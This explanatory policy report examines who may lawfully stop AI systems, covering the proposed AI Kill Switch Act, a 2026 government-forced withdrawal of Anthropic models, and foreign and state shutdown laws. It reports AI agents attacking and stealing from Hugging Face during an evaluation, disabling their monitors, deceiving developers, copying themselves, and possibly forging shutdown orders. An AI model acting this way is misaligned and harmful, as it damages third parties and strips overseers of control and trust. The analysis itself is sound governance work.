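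The case for letting people decide whether to stop a system is strongest where stopping it could kill someone, as in a hospital or a chemical plant. Elsewhere, the system could stop automatically, and people could then decide whether to restart it. If a company still wants managers to be able to cancel an automatic stop, it could require written reasons from two of them, send those reasons to an outside evaluator, and have the cancellation expire after an hour. The managers would then have to give new written reasons every hour to keep the system running.

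## Who may order a shutdown, and what does the law require?

If managers keep cancelling an automatic stop, a system can keep running until someone outside the company makes them stop it. Perez found no American AI law that lets an official halt a system in operation. The US government has nevertheless got two leading models withdrawn by using export controls, which were not designed for this purpose.

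### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days after the release, Anthropic withdrew both models because of a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees.

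The directive restricted who could use the models but did not prohibit running them. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using both. A similar directive would have done little against OpenAI's agents in July, because American staff could have kept running them inside the company.

The government pointed to a way to bypass the filters, but published neither the directive nor a specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

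Later that month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, also under protest. The government based that request on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so it gave officials no basis for the directive or the request to OpenAI.

Anthropic cooperated and still controlled its models, so the episode is a poor guide to what would happen if a company refused an order or could no longer carry it out.

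### Four questions about any power to stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering task, when most of the difficulty lies in the rules around the switch. He asks four questions of any such arrangement:

- What can people stop, and at which point?
- Who may stop it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts when people decide or dispute this?

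Anyone may press the button to stop an escalator, and the sight of a trapped passenger is enough evidence to do so, with no expertise needed. In June, by contrast, only what could be stopped was clear, because Anthropic could cut off access to the model. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the evidence and about who should have the final say on the model's safety, and no statute settled who had the authority.

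Perez then examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, which he defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to halt. Three of the seven target a running system: the European Union's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law. The other four suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. For example, a Californian law requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content.

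The survey doesn't cover every country or laws on older activities such as driving, though some of those laws let officials take automated vehicles off the road. None of the 40 instruments it reviews covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on, and none specifies who may let a stopped system resume.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would fill part of this gap. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

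The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It also covers any company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

The limits are high enough that neither the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example nor the small firm using it would be covered. Training that model takes about 4.4 million hours on one H100 chip, which costs $11 million at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. That is about a ninth of the threshold.

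Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to:

1. stop a model from producing outputs,
2. end users' access to it,
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk, and
4. shut the system down.

The department could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The bill defines four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage; a system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario".

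That last term is much broader than what an engineer would call loss of control. It covers a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, such as by changing safety restrictions or accessing its own weights without permission. The people responsible might still be able to stop such a system with an ordinary command.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company then has to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data, and report to Congress.

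A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in over $20 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay the fine for a few days than to shut the system down. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, though that takes time.

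Another clause excuses minor violations and technical defects if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a late form, but a company that discovered during an emergency that its shutdown mechanism didn't work could argue that this was a technical defect and avoid a fine by repairing it within the 30 days. The bill doesn't require regular tests of the mechanism, although the department's rules could.

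The bill had not become law by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of a Democratic House. The bill will be hard to pass. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation.

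### Would the bill have helped in July?

The bill's text on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, and press coverage presented it as a response. The earlier drafting date may explain why the bill fits the incident badly.

The bill's biggest weakness here is its exception for testing. An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation". Lawyers for the department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company's servers falls outside one. OpenAI could answer that the exception also covers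 "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. This argument shouldn't delay a shutdown order, and Congress could avoid it by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

Broadband Breakfast also points out that one of the models had not been released, whereas the bill concerns systems offered to third parties. This obstacle may be smaller, because the bill applies the third-party test to the company and defines a covered system by computing cost alone. Once a company qualifies through one product, the department could plausibly claim authority over its unreleased models too.

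Timing is also a problem, because a company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The table shows how the deadline changes depending on when OpenAI could be said to have known, assuming the testing exception doesn't apply.

| When OpenAI "became aware" | Report due | Situation by then |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May, when a team saw forbidden internet access | About 10 June | The attack on Hugging Face was a month away |
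| 27 June, when responders traced the first alert | 12 July | Agents had begun stealing Hugging Face data the day before |
| 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the tests | 3 August | OpenAI had switched off the last model five days earlier |

The department wouldn't have to wait for the report, because it could act on information from anyone. But the bill doesn't create a channel for victims such as Hugging Face to report an attack.

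Officials would also have to determine that an incident "has occurred". For deaths and economic damage, this means waiting until the harm is done. The other three kinds of incident can occur well before any harm. When agents disabled their monitors at OpenAI in October, during ordinary coding work, the department might have been able to act at once. The bill also requires the department to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, when there is a credible risk of an incident. The department would have to build those measures into its rules, because the emergency power applies only after an incident has occurred.

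The bill's audit clause is useful because it would have led to an outside check of a confirmation like the premature report of 23 July that a whole family of OpenAI models was off.

All of this depends on the company still being able to stop its system. If copies are running on stolen machines, the company may be unable to obey the order. The Brown University example of an agent in a rented data centre is almost as difficult. The mid-sized firm that runs the agent probably earns too little from it to be covered by the bill, and the large developer that licensed the model doesn't control the agent. Perez notes that the bill contains no measure aimed at servers, chips or electricity, so the department couldn't order the data centre to stop the agent instead.

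### Other countries and California

Other laws answer some of these questions better, but none of them answers them all.

| Measure | Who may demand a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | When that person decides to intervene |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission, which can have a general-purpose model withdrawn or recalled | When it considers this necessary |
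| Korea's informatization act, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's AI law, Article 12 | The competent state agency | After a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | It requires only a report |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident |

**European Union.** Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or lending, to include a "stop" button or something similar that lets a human overseer interrupt the system. The system must then halt in a safe state, but the law doesn't define "safe state". No public authority may press the button. An organisation using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used according to the maker's instructions, but the maker knows far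 more about the system. The small firm's software agent would probably not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's power over general-purpose models, such as the one the small firm's agent runs on, is stronger. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to withdraw a model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the voluntary code, though, this power doesn't cover copies running inside the company.

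**Korea.** Article 60 is the closest of these laws to an emergency power, because it applies before anyone is hurt and doesn't depend on the company's own judgement. Whoever receives a request to activate an "emergency shutdown" must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that developers build the function, so a system may not have one. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to implement emergency shutdown. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because all central agencies share it and no dedicated organisation supports it.

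**Vietnam.** Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national law in his survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension.

**United Kingdom.** Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. The government refused a proposed amendment on shutting down data centres.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law exempts such deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it. ExploitGym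 was designed to test hacking, not deception, so the exemption would probably not have covered agents that deceived OpenAI during it.

SB 53 doesn't specify what officials should do with a report or give them power to stop the model. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter general reporting deadline of 72 hours. Congress may override such rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, would stop states from imposing new reporting duties on AI developers, though Broadband Breakfast reports that a November outline from one sponsor would keep stricter state laws.

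**The United States and China.** A national order may have no force if the agent is running abroad. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the US announced a channel for AI incidents. After a further summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control". A working channel could help one government ask the other to disconnect a server, but neither has publicly promised to grant such a request.

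### The law on cutting power

If the company can't stop its system, officials might try to cut off its electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough. Heatmap News explains that grid rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly, and don't account for events inside a computing facility that endanger people thousands of miles away.

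Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic option when private firms won't act voluntarily. A court can order a data-centre operator to shut down a customer's machines, which also avoids the problem of backup generators. But someone has to find the machines, identify the operator and persuade a judge before the agent copies itself. Legal powers to force internet carriers to disconnect a site are either untested or meant for other purposes.

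They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The Kill Switch Act is open to the same criticism when the AI company can't act. Their study covers only US domestic law, so it doesn't show whether other countries could cut power faster.

Without legal powers over infrastructure, responders depend on goodwill. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

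### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez also looked at what happens in practice, using about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories classified each case independently, using definitions written beforehand. Perez removed 187 cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, resolved disagreements by set rules and decided the hard cases himself.

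In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. The other 241 ended as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| An infrastructure provider cut it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop | 32 |

Built-in switches account for only 13 per cent of the stops. Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the systems that nobody stopped. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In 632, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing.

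Most of these incidents have little in common with loss of control, so the numbers are weaker evidence for new legal powers than they seem. Most involve harms such as deepfakes and biased classification, and under Perez's rules the spread of AI-made content counted as a legal gap. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that acted with limited supervision, and only two involved a system that resisted being stopped.

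The pattern for those 120 cases is quite different. People stopped the system in 38 of them, or 32 per cent. In 30 others, mostly involving vehicles and robots, they lacked the technology to stop it, and in just 5 they lacked the legal authority. In the remaining 47, a stop was available and nobody used it. So for the systems most like a runaway agent, the record supports drills and clear responsibilities more than new powers to order a stop.

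Even this smaller group should be treated with caution. A system's autonomy was among the classifications on which the two models agreed least. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent of all incidents. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five of them.

The 80 per cent figure isn't the failure rate of AI shutdowns in general, because systems stopped before they do harm are less likely to be reported. Perez also defines a stop strictly. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez doesn't count this as a stop, because the harm was already over.

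### Abuse of the power, and its absence

A government with the power to shut down AI services could use it against a company that had criticised the government, or threaten to use it to win a contract dispute. Businesses that had done nothing wrong would also lose the service. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act has raised concerns about continuity among companies that rely on these models. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. An attacker, or an AI system, could plausibly forge a shutdown order and disable services that hospitals or air traffic controllers need.

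The bill's safeguards against abuse are uneven. Consultation, proportionality and the report to Congress help, but a company's quickest remedy is to ask the official who issued the order to reconsider it, which can take a week. A company at the revenue threshold would lose almost $10 million in that time. The appeals court has no deadline, and the order has no expiry date. The definition of an incident is also so broad that officials could probably find one at any large AI company, since models quite often do things their developers didn't intend.

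Leaving the power to order a shutdown out of the law doesn't prevent abuse. In June, the government obtained a worldwide withdrawal without publishing its order or its evidence. A statute that required reasons, a time limit and court review would have constrained officials more than the export rules appear to have. It might also have let them ask for something narrower than a ban on foreigners.

The July incident is weaker evidence for a new shutdown power than supporters of that power suggest. During the attack, no official knew that OpenAI's models were behind it, so the government could not have ordered the company to stop them. OpenAI was willing to stop its models once it understood what they had done. Faster reporting, including from victims, would have been more useful than a power to order a shutdown. An order matters more when a company knows what its models are doing and won't stop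 them, or when it can't stop them and someone else can.

Perez proposes an emergency power for this second case. A designated agency could order cloud providers, model-hosting services and the operators of agents' connections to other systems to interrupt a specified activity. With each order, the agency would give its reasons, limit disruption to other customers and state the conditions for restarting. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could have it reviewed promptly. The parties would have to agree on a shutdown plan before the system went into use, because no single company controls every place where an agent can be stopped.

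Under such a law, an official could have ordered the small firm's provider to turn off the server, even if the firm believed its agent's reassuring emails. The provider would need a way to check that the order was genuine, such as calling the agency on a number it already had. The agency would also need people on duty at night who understood the evidence, and Perez doesn't say how governments would find them.
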